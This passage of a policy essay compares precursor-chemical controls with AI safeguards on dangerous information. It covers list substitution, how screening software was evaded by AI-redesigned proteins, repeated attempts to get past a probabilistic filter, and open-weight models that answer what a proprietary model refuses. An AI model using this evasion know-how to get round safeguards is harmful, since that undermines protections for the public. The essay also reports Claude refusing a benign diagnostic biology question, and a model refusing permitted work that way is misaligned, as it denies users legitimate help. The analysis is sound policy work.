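| 2003–04 Canadian rules | Hospital admissions up about 20% after each of the last two phases | Until data ended in 2005 |

The reviewers found that the successful measures had removed a critical ingredient, at least until traffickers adapted. One of the three main causes of failure was that some rules covered chemicals drug-makers were hardly using. For example, the 1989 law disrupted the heroin trade by controlling a chemical in its pure form, but a 2005 rule on mixtures containing that chemical had no measurable effect. The reviewers add that the later rule may have closed off a future alternative, an effect that a study of current prices would miss.

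Other rules were aimed at small producers when large ones supplied most of the market. Limits on medicine sales often failed for this reason.

The third cause was that producers found other suppliers or that imports replaced local production. The Czech Republic, whose market had many small producers, tightened its rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no overall change in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but organised crime became more involved.

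Of the two Mexican measures in the table, closing one company had a much larger measured effect than banning the chemicals nationwide a year later. The ban may have had less left to achieve by then, but the difference also fits the explanation about concentrated supply. A broad rule adds little if officials have already removed the main source or cannot reach it.

The split of 14 to 23 is only a rough guide, because the reviewers did not judge every measure by the same criterion. They counted several limits on medicine sales as effective because the number of laboratories fell, even though there was no sign that the drug became harder to get. A measure can also appear to fail because there was little left to reduce. Oregon's prescription rule had no measurable effect on laboratory seizures, but the state already had few laboratories when the rule took effect.

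The entries are not fully independent either. The reviewers count the closure of an American company in 1995 and a federal law that took effect that August as two successes. They attribute the price rise that Dobkin and Nicosia measured to the closure, whereas the Mississippi researchers attribute the rise to a federal restriction. The two measures came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

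Even the finding that medicine limits left prices unchanged is open to question. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, included in the review, estimated that state laws raised methamphetamine prices by 30–55%, depending on distance from the Mexican border, and that the rise would have been several times larger without extra imports. *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?* (Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive, 2011) found mixed results for earlier restrictions on shops in California and nationally, with some evidence that prices fell and purity rose.

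### How strong the studies are

These laws were not assigned at random. In 24 of the 26 studies, researchers used an interrupted time series, measuring an outcome repeatedly before and after a change and looking for a break in the pattern. The method works well when the break is sharp and nothing else that could affect the outcome happened at the same time. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as reasonably low overall, but in seven studies they saw a high risk that some other event had influenced the result.

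The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the studies come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. None covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid involved in many recent overdose deaths, and the latest intervention dates from 2010. The studies rarely examine enforcement, so they can't show whether a law worked because it existed or because officials pursued offenders. Most also treat each law as a single measure, so a government couldn't tell from them whether the record-keeping, the limits on sales or the power to stop a shipment made the law successful.

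These successes are hard to see in total US drug deaths, which doubled roughly every eight years for four decades, apparently regardless of changes in policy (Brookings, 2024). This doesn't contradict the better studies, since a fall in methamphetamine admissions in California could easily be too small to notice in a national total covering every drug. But it is a reason not to expect controls on a few chemicals to solve the wider problem.

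Deaths have since begun to fall. In its post *Beyond the "fentanyl drought"*, INPUD, a network of people who use drugs, discusses research linking this decline to changes in the fentanyl supply, and objects to treating a disrupted supply as a policy success. Supply can change for many reasons, so the decline in deaths is not yet evidence that precursor controls work.

### The dispute over James Cunningham's research

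Twelve of the 26 studies come from a team led by James Cunningham, who is not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study. These twelve include the only heroin study and two of the three on cocaine. Giommoni reviewed all twelve in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (2024) before working on the larger Cardiff review.

The team used statistical models to test whether an outcome shifted when a rule took effect, allowing for trends and seasonal patterns. In ten of the studies they also checked a comparison series, usually for a drug the rule should not have affected. If methamphetamine arrests fall and marijuana arrests don't, a general change in policing is a less likely explanation. The heroin study had no comparison series, which makes its 93% price rise harder to attribute to the rule.

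Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, responded to an early paper from the team that linked three federal laws to large falls in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions. They compared these results with other national data. After the 1989 law, emergency departments also recorded far fewer cases involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana. The law covered chemicals for cocaine and heroin, but marijuana production needs no precursors, so something else was probably reducing drug cases too. One possible cause is the crackdown on cocaine that the US and Colombian governments began that year.

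The 1995 law did better. Emergency cases involving methamphetamine fell by 31% nationally while those for other drugs rose slightly, and the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. Yet Reuter and Caulkins found no rise in the national price that year, which casts doubt on the claim that the price tripled. Dobkin and Nicosia used California data, according to Pollack's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, so a brief regional rise might not have shown up in national figures. The other measures gave weaker evidence that the third law, in 1997, had worked.

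Reuter and Caulkins also objected that the team had measured the size of the initial fall, although the benefit depends on how long the fall lasts, and had not compared that benefit with the costs of the controls. Drug-makers may adapt within two years, while legitimate businesses must continue to do the paperwork. Blemings and Cunningham (2024) raise this concern in the title of their review of the research, *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*.

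Giommoni's criticisms mostly concern later studies. The team found that a 2006 US rule on a cocaine-processing chemical affected American cocaine prices almost immediately. But cocaine takes about 18 to 24 months to get from Colombian fields to American streets, so a shortage at the processing stage should take some time to reach buyers. The team attributes the quick effect to producers having no stockpiles of the chemical. Giommoni finds this plausible for methamphetamine, which has a shorter supply chain, but much less so for cocaine.

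In 2006, Colombia also changed its strategy to put more effort into disrupting cocaine production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, its seizures rose by 60% and it shut down 26% more laboratories. This could explain at least part of the American shortage.

The team also chose dates inconsistently. In two studies, they dated Mexico's restrictions from November 2005, when the country began to cut imports. In a third, they also counted January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten controls, and which coincided with a sharp change in their data. Giommoni found no proof of deliberate manipulation but asked the team to explain the choice, and recommended that researchers register their methods before future studies.

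Caulkins, one of the early critics, later called the team's 2015 cocaine paper the "most significant drug policy paper of this century", and added that if it was not, it must be wrong. The Cardiff reviewers sensibly suggest looking at other countries that import cocaine from South America. If the 2006 rule disrupted production there, those countries' markets should have changed at about the same time.

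Until someone checks this, the evidence on methamphetamine in the 1990s deserves the most confidence, because separate researchers using different data reached broadly similar conclusions about 1995. The longest-lasting effects in the table come from the more disputed studies. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* (2022) describes the cocaine results as temporary and their cause as unclear.

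### Explosives precursors

Controls on explosives precursors are a closer parallel to weapons safeguards, since they are meant to prevent rare attacks. Some of these chemicals are used in household and garden products. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides the chemicals it covers into two groups.

Members of the public can buy restricted chemicals above set concentrations only if their country runs a licensing scheme and they hold a licence. Officials deciding on a licence consider whether the applicant has a genuine need, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether they have a criminal record. Professional users do not need a licence, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use, and keep the details for 18 months.

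Anyone can buy chemicals in the second group, but sellers and online marketplaces have to report suspicious transactions in either group to a national contact point within 24 hours. A purchase might be suspicious because the customer can't explain what it is for or wants far more than a household would use.

The regulation combines most of the approaches that AI developers are considering. A list determines which sales need attention, licences work like tiered access, and the reporting duty requires sellers to judge a buyer's purpose. Sellers can report a sale without proof of bad intent.

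The US National Academies considered similar measures in a 2018 report, *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*. The options ranged from voluntary measures, such as training shop staff, to restrictions on sales to the public. The committee recommended a more detailed and rigorous analysis of specific proposals.

Such an analysis is difficult because there are so few attacks to count, whereas drug researchers had thousands of hospital admissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country averages two bombings a year and a new law halves the risk. The expected number of bombings over five years would fall from ten to five. But even if the law did nothing, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer. A real study would be even less certain, because nobody knows the true average and other things, such as policing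 and the number of people planning attacks, change over five years.

Officials can count reports of suspicious purchases instead, but these are hard to interpret. Reports might rise because more people are planning attacks or because shop staff are better trained, and they might fall because the rules have deterred attackers or because sellers have stopped paying attention. Investigating the reports would show how many involved a real plot, but not how many people gave up before trying to buy anything. AI developers have the same difficulty with flagged conversations, and the chemical and biological attacks they try to prevent are rarer than bombings.

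## How substitution weakens a list and how regulators respond

When a government controls a chemical, people who want it for an illegal purpose can look for another that does the same job, or buy the original in a country with looser rules. Officials eventually notice, gather evidence and list the replacement, and people start looking for another. This process, called substitution, helps explain why controls on drug chemicals so often lose their effect, and it would weaken any AI safeguard that consists of a list of forbidden items.

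### How lists fall behind

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors how governments apply the UN drug treaties. The 1988 treaty has two tables of precursors that its members must control. According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025), governments used the board's alert system to report more than 500 incidents involving precursors and equipment in the year to 1 November 2024. The incidents involved 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control.

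That is about one in eight. The figure may make the tables look worse than they are, because it counts kinds of chemical, not amounts, so a single jar of an obscure chemical counts as much as a container-load of another. A successful control would also tend to produce a low share, since it drives people away from the listed chemicals. But those people evidently had plenty of alternatives, and INCB now describes unlisted chemicals as a major source of supply for illegal drug-making.

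Some of the alternatives are ordinary industrial products. Others are what the board calls designer precursors, which are close relatives of a listed chemical, made specifically to avoid the controls. They usually have no recognised lawful use.

Listing substitute chemicals takes a while. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has to collect evidence that traffickers are using a chemical before the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it. On 19 March 2024 the commission voted to add 18 chemicals to the tables, 16 of them designer precursors, which brought the total to 51. The change took effect on 3 December, eight and a half months later, partly because governments get 180 days after formal notice. INCB has also asked for separate customs codes so that officials can identify these chemicals in trade records, but the next edition of the codes is not due until 2028.

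The controls on fentanyl precursors show the cycle over a longer period. Governments put two precursors under UN control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. That makes seven, the same total the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives.

INCB warns that traffickers also exploit differences between countries' controls. About 50 countries control at least one chemical that is not in the UN tables, but they do not all control the same ones. Even one country's rules can vary by destination. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that Chinese exporters now need a permit to send any of 18 chemicals, up from 16, to those three countries. A separate list of 41 applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports elsewhere need no such permit, which exempts much legitimate trade but leaves more of the control work to importing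 countries.

### Four responses compared

Regulators have tried four main responses, and none of them is fast, broad and painless all at once.

| Response | Speed | Breadth | Effect on lawful trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding items one by one | Weeks to years for each item | Named items, sometimes with simple variants | Predictable, and usually small |
| Listing whole families | Slow to agree, then immediate for new relatives | Existing and future members of the family | Can include useful compounds and leave laboratories unsure of the rules |
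| Watch lists and voluntary reporting | Fast, with no treaty vote | Wide, but only where governments and companies take part | Light |
| Purpose-based offences | Immediate for any new chemical | Any chemical | Very light, but officials need evidence of intent |

Companies can comply with one-by-one listing fairly easily, because they can look up whether they sell a listed chemical. Listing can also be faster than the UN's process. The DEA gave notice on 1 July 2026 that it meant to control several synthetic drugs, and followed up on 25–26 August (Malkin 2026, *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16*). US law lets the agency impose temporary controls this quickly to avoid an imminent hazard to the public. The order covering three of the drugs, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (DEA 2026), expires in August 2028 unless the agency extends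 it or makes it permanent.

The European Union takes longer to control precursors. Its drugs agency assessed nine in 2025, and the resulting controls applied from 18 September 2026, according to EUDA (2026).

Even with an eight-week process, officials respond late because they can name a substance only after someone has found it. According to Forensic's *2026 Data Shows Continuing Diversification of the NPS Market*, countries had reported 1,525 new psychoactive drugs to a UN warning system by August 2026, including 110 that appeared for the first time in the latest reporting period.

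### Listing a whole family

Regulators use family-wide listing to try to get ahead of producers. The rule describes a shared chemical structure, so it covers related chemicals that nobody has yet sold. A UN resolution of March 2022 encouraged governments to control groups of related precursors this way, and INCB welcomed it as a means of stopping producers from substituting one close relative for another.

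Canada has since extended its control on one fentanyl precursor to the chemical's derivatives and analogues, which covers a second precursor that the UN had to add by name. China also went beyond the UN tables. It controls every compound of a certain type in three precursor families, while the tables list only some of them.

The United States has applied the idea to finished drugs. In 2018 the DEA temporarily placed fentanyl-related substances in its strictest category as a class, and Congress made this permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. The act also simplified registration for some scientists who study drugs in that category, which is sensible when a rule covers compounds whose properties nobody has examined.

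China's 2019 class-wide control of fentanyl had the clearest result. The Congressional Research Service cites a DEA estimate that China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that officials seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. In March 2025, the State Department reported that officials had detected almost no fentanyl or close chemical relatives arriving directly from China since the change.

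But fentanyl did not disappear from American streets. Traffickers in Mexico took over much of the production and bought many of their precursors from China. A class-wide rule can only stop substitution within the class. This one prevented sellers from swapping one version of the drug for another, so the trade moved to another country and to an earlier stage of the supply chain.

A definition broad enough to cover compounds nobody has made yet can also restrict people with legitimate purposes, and it may include a future medicine. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* lists medicines, batteries, cosmetics, water treatment and fertilisers among the essential uses of drug precursors. A broad definition also makes compliance harder, since a laboratory has to work out whether each new compound fits it.

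### Watching without banning

A government that is unsure about a chemical can watch it before deciding whether to control it. INCB keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that drug-makers are known to use, and in 2024 it sent national authorities a fuller version that named the individual related chemicals each entry covers. The board intends this version for officials and relevant companies and does not publish it. Outsiders can't check it for omissions, just as they can't check xAI's private list of critical steps, though many governments can check INCB's.

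Exporting countries can also warn importing ones about shipments of unlisted chemicals. Authorities in 15 countries do this through an INCB system, and 66 governments regularly receive the notices. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) adds that more than 100 companies regularly share information with governments about emerging synthetic drugs and related chemicals.

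This puts very little burden on honest traders and can begin as soon as somebody spots a problem. Its weakness is that it relies on people volunteering, which is unlikely to work better than mandatory reporting, and governments are often late even with that. Only 81 of the 1988 treaty's 191 member states sent INCB their annual precursor data by the June 2024 deadline.

Purpose-based offences avoid the need to name chemicals. The US Controlled Substances Act, for instance, makes it a crime to possess any chemical while knowing or intending that someone will use it to make an illegal drug, so a new substitute gives the offender no legal advantage. But as with the catch-all export rules, officials first have to find out what the buyer intends.

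### Europe's attempt to combine them

The EU is trying to combine several of these responses in one law. Its current system lists individual substances and sets strict conditions on trading them. Bąkowski (2026) explains in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that changes in drug markets have strained this system. The European Commission blames designer precursors in particular, and in December 2025 it proposed a single regulation to replace the two now in force.

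The proposal would ban designer precursors, with limited exceptions for research and innovation. Honest companies have almost no reason to buy these chemicals, so a ban would have little effect on them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), two European Parliament committees voted 85 to four in November for a draft that would make online marketplaces check a seller's authorisation before a listing appears.

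The EESC's *New rules on drug precursors*, an opinion from the EU's economic and social advisory committee, warns that listing groups of substances could leave research laboratories unsure what the law covers. The committee wants quick official answers about particular variants, simpler notification for small quantities of designer precursors, and free or much cheaper licences for universities. These requests seem modest, given that a doctoral student, unlike a drug company, probably can't pay a lawyer to interpret how a group is defined.

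The regulation is not yet law. BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an automated legislative tracker, showed Parliament and the national governments still negotiating on 13 November 2026. It also lists a three-year delay between the law's entry into force and the date most of it applies. Even if the negotiators agreed at once, the new rules would be unlikely to apply before 2030, four years after the Commission proposed them. Part of the Commission's aim was to speed up regulation.

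### How the Novichoks reached the Schedules

Chemical weapons regulators update their lists even less often. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the Soviet Union developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, so they were older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet the Salisbury agent was not on the treaty's Schedules, according to the CBW Events report on the treaty's 2019 conference.

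Chemistry World points out that the attack still broke the convention's general ban. However, the chemical was not subject to the routine monitoring that comes with a listing.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW decision *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first. TribLive reports that it relented after making its own proposal, and the member states adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The two decisions added Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

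That was 27 months after the attack, and it was the first time governments had changed the Schedules since the treaty began. Listing brought the strictest declaration and inspection duties. Chemistry World reports that the OPCW monitors permitted stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals down to milligrams, and that listing the Novichoks also lets it monitor purchases of their precursors.

The new entries covered whole families as well as a single compound, but a gap soon appeared. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW reported that October that the agent resembled the newly listed ones in structure but was not on the Schedules. The ban on purposes again covered a chemical missing from the list.

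### Why a leaky list can still help

A list can do some good even when producers switch to unlisted chemicals. The substitutes may cost more, be harder to find or work less well. Switching also takes time, as the 1995 methamphetamine shortage showed.

A trafficker who switches to a substitute to avoid one set of officials may also look more suspicious to another, provided somebody is checking. Someone who orders a common industrial chemical can claim, perhaps truthfully, to run a dye works. Someone who orders a designer precursor can't plausibly say the same, because no dye works needs one. INCB marks the chemicals on its surveillance list that have no recognised lawful use and asks governments to take specific measures against them.

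Some traffickers don't switch to a substitute before a chemical is listed. In March 2025, officials used INCB's system of export notices to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug, according to the UN Information Service. The UN had added the chemical to its control tables only three months earlier.

This argument is probably stronger for weapons than for drugs, at least when the buyer is a small group. The drug trade is large enough to support suppliers who make chemicals to order, and a drug-maker can recover from a few failed batches. A group planning a single attack has no such suppliers, and two or three failures might end the project. A list hinders a state much less, as the Soviet Union's creation of a new class of nerve agents suggests.

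The benefit of listing an item also depends on how good the best substitute is. If the substitute is cheap, common and just as effective, listing the original will do little except add paperwork for honest companies. Regulators often can't know this in advance.

### When software proposes the substitute

AI developers can update their lists faster than diplomats can. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in several weeks, without needing 191 governments to agree. But users can still switch to another company's model, much as producers can move to another country, and developers cannot list a molecule that nobody has described yet.

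*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a drug-discovery system that, in less than six hours, proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, but many were not on any list. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted or whether a chemist could produce them. The study is evidence that a list of named chemicals will always be incomplete, but it is much weaker evidence that AI makes chemical weapons easier to build.

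Family-wide rules would cover some of these molecules, but software can also suggest molecules outside known families. A developer could instead write a rule based on effects, covering any molecule likely to be very toxic to people. In theory this would close the gap, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary medical research, since chemists designing a drug need to know whether it is poisonous.

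Biology has a similar problem, and researchers have tested a partial remedy. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA use screening software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some of this software missed the DNA that encodes them. The team worked with the software's makers on updates, which caught most but not all of the redesigned versions. Like a family-wide listing, the updated software has to cover altered relatives of a listed item as well as the item itself.

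## Where knowledge differs from a chemical

Someone who buys a controlled chemical leaves traces. The supplier weighs the order, a carrier ships it, and both keep records that an inspector can compare. A buyer who uses up the chemical has to order more, which gives officials another chance to notice.

Almost none of this applies to a fact. People can copy a fact without losing any of it, keep it for years and pass it to anyone. A fact also has no weight, so there is no equivalent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection thresholds, which are set in kilograms and tonnes.

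Facts are also very hard to take back once released. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), a directive on how US agencies handle secrets, lets an agency reclassify information it has properly released only if that information is "reasonably recoverable". The agency has to know who most of the holders are and be able to contact them. For anything released online, the agency must also consider how often people opened it and whether they copied it. An answer that a chatbot had given to a few thousand strangers would plainly fail this test.

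The comparison with chemicals works better for advice. A chemist whose experiment fails needs help with that particular failure and can't get it in advance, because nobody knows yet what will go wrong. The chemist has to return to the model, much as a drug-maker has to return to a supplier. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may have a better record than a chemical seller, since it includes the question in the customer's own words. Open-weight models remove this advantage, because anyone who downloads one can keep getting advice without returning to the developer.

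### Supplying a market and supplying one attack

The 1995 methamphetamine shortage did so much damage to the trade because drug-makers need steady supplies, but an attacker may need an answer only once. If a safeguard cut an attacker off for four months, roughly the time methamphetamine prices took to recover, the attacker might wait. A delay still has some value, since it gives the police more time to find a plot and the plotters more time to abandon it.

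Leaks also matter more with knowledge than with chemicals. If officials remove 90% of a critical precursor and drug-makers find no substitute, production falls by about 90%. But if a filter blocks 90% of attempts to get a particular fact, someone who can make 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting it. A developer can lower that chance by suspending the account after a few failures, but a single successful attempt still gives the person the whole fact.

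The attacker still needs materials and the skill to use them. Precursor controls therefore remain a second barrier when an AI safeguard fails, at least for chemical weapons.

### How long the strongest models stay ahead

Officials succeeded in 1995 by putting pressure on a few suppliers. The strongest AI models also come from a few companies, and very few others could afford to train one. But a finished model is a set of files, and once a company publishes them, people can copy them as easily as any other information. A developer that withholds an answer therefore benefits from concentrated supply only if no open-weight model can give an equally good one.

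Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the scores of leading open-weight models on a general index and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each score. *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons by the research group Epoch AI. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a leading Chinese model. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

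| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best US open-weight model, same index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January, general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, CAISI's own set of tests | About 6 months |
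| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's own set of tests | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks may arise because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

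Even the larger estimates suggest that a restriction loses much of its effect within a year. On Raschka's measure, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1's score by 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 first reached it. Anthropic was still blocking the use of Fable for research biology at the time.

However, a general score doesn't measure biology skill specifically. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one widely used index tests Fable 5 with its fallbacks in place, so Fable's lead in virology without them could be larger than such an index suggests.

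None of the estimates in the table isolates chemistry or biology. The closest evidence comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

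### The question Claude refused

In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked Claude and several open-weight models a question from their own research field, how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in patient samples. Breaking open the cells helps laboratories remove human DNA and find the DNA of an infection. Their blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered.

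Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, and Opus 5 scored 75%. The comparison slightly favors the two open-weight models because they ran at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran at high effort. At high effort, Kimi also scored 75% and DeepSeek scored 60%. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

This was one prompt with one grader, so it is weak evidence about which models are better at biology. But it does show that a refusal can achieve little when another company offers the same answer. The researchers only had to switch models, and anyone with worse motives could do the same. But their question was about diagnosing infections, so the result doesn't show that an open-weight model could get a weapon-maker past a critical step.

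### Secret wholes with public parts

Governments have also tried to control information itself, and US secrecy rules cover harmless pieces of information that become dangerous when combined. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an executive order that let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship had to qualify as secret itself, and no single item could already reveal it. A 2010 directive keeps a version of this rule.

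Classification by compilation makes a collection of information secret while leaving its parts public, so it is a close legal parallel to refusing only end-to-end assistance. Specialists have argued for decades about whether it can work. In 1956, a Defense Department committee complained that classifying such compilations was an "attempt to do the impossible". *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that it usually can't work, because an adversary can reassemble the public parts. US nuclear officials follow what some call the keystone principle, which holds that if a compilation is secret, at least one of its parts must be secret too.

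For an AI developer, the keystone principle supports guarding critical steps. If a model freely explains every stage of a project, refusing to put the stages in order may add little protection.

The chapter treats a compilation differently when the person making it adds expertise. A clerk who copies out a list adds nothing to what is already known, but an expert adds to it by picking out the reliable data or commenting on its accuracy. A capable model is much more like the expert, because it can explain which of several published methods is likely to work in a user's circumstances, a judgement that may not appear in any of the sources. An assembled answer can therefore give real uplift even when every fact in it is public.

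The chapter also argues that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does none, because zeros add up to zero. But it concedes in a footnote that this may fail if officials weigh risks against benefits. In an invented example, ten facts each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, so officials would release any one of them. If the risks add up but all ten facts provide the same single benefit, releasing the whole set brings a risk of 10 for a benefit of 3. A developer that judges each answer separately could make this mistake.

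In a case that reached an appeals court in 1982, a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Army rules said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the full set, reasoning that different people could assemble it anyway by requesting the ratings one at a time. The Army insisted that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. The appeals court deferred to the Army and reversed the order. By then even a single unit's ratings were confidential, because the Army had changed its rules immediately after refusing the reporter.

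The Army began by protecting the whole and ended up restricting the parts. An AI developer could easily do the same if it doubts it can spot someone collecting the pieces of a project one at a time.

Even a developer that can see the pieces of information has to decide how many are too many. The chapter describes a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. The rule leaves unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or of 498, should be secret. Chemical inspectors can use a threshold in tonnes, but related answers differ too much in importance for a simple count to work.

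### Punishing the purpose

After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Congress asked the US Department of Justice how easily the public could find instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction. The department responded with *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997). Investigators found detailed instructions in reference books and underground publications and on the early Internet, and a quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 relevant publications. Some of the useful material came from manuals written for farmers, engineers and soldiers.

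The US Department of Justice found circumstantial evidence that offenders had relied on published instructions in a number of crimes, and law enforcement agencies expected this to continue. Public availability reduces a chatbot's uplift, but some may remain if the chatbot saves a person the work of finding a text and judging whether it is correct.

A general ban was not realistic because the First Amendment usually prevents the government from punishing people who publish truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous. It gives much less protection to speech that is part of a crime, such as helping someone commit one.

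Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a narrower offence in 1995. Her amendment covered information about making explosives, "in whole or in part", if the distributor intended it to be used for a crime or knew that it probably would be. The department recommended a tighter test for knowledge, requiring the distributor to know that a particular recipient had criminal plans. A publisher who was fairly sure that one of 10,000 readers was dangerous would no longer meet the knowledge test.

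The Senate approved Feinstein's proposal unanimously in 1995 and 1996, but negotiators removed it from the final bill both times. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that free-speech concerns helped delay the law over three Congresses, and that the department's report strengthened the case for it. The law that eventually passed forbids teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the offender intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to.

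This control depends on purpose, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. Someone who knows what the recipient is planning can break the law with a short explanation, while a library can lend a complete engineering manual to a reader it has no reason to suspect. The law let prosecutors punish deliberate helpers but did not try to remove the published instructions.

AI companies have more freedom than Congress to withhold information, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The department's distinction is still useful to them. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that some are malicious without having any reason to suspect the person asking a particular question. Refusing that person is a precaution against users as a whole, and the developer has to justify it by the danger of the answer.

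### Holding back the details of a flu virus

In autumn 2011, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had each produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board advised against publishing either paper with complete data and experimental details, according to the recommendations quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*.

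The board feared a bioterror attack. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also feared an accidental release, because publishing the details might encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, and the editor of *Nature* called the recommendation unprecedented.

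This control would have restricted component knowledge. Everyone would have learned that such a virus was possible, but only selected people would have seen how the scientists made it. OpenAI similarly has a policy of explaining biology without giving laboratory instructions.

*Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to cut the details if the US government found a way to send the complete papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. Participants at a later meeting judged this limited distribution impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, 2012).

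The access plan's failure was one reason, but NIH, the US government's medical research agency, explains that the board also had clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of disease, and new security information. In April the government accepted the board's advice, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*.

Journals were in a harder position than AI developers are now, because a journal gives every reader the same paper and can't quietly withdraw a method that turns out to be dangerous. A developer can change its rules the next day, and Anthropic and OpenAI already run access programmes of the kind the journals lacked. But the people running those programmes could also disagree about what to allow, as the board did when a third of its members voted differently from the rest on the same paper.

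### Which lessons carry over

The lesson of 1995 applies to AI only where a few companies still control the supply. It supports withholding the newest model's help with hard research problems while that model keeps its lead, and reviewing the restriction whenever a strong open-weight model appears. It provides very little support for withholding a textbook explanation of why a pesticide is toxic.

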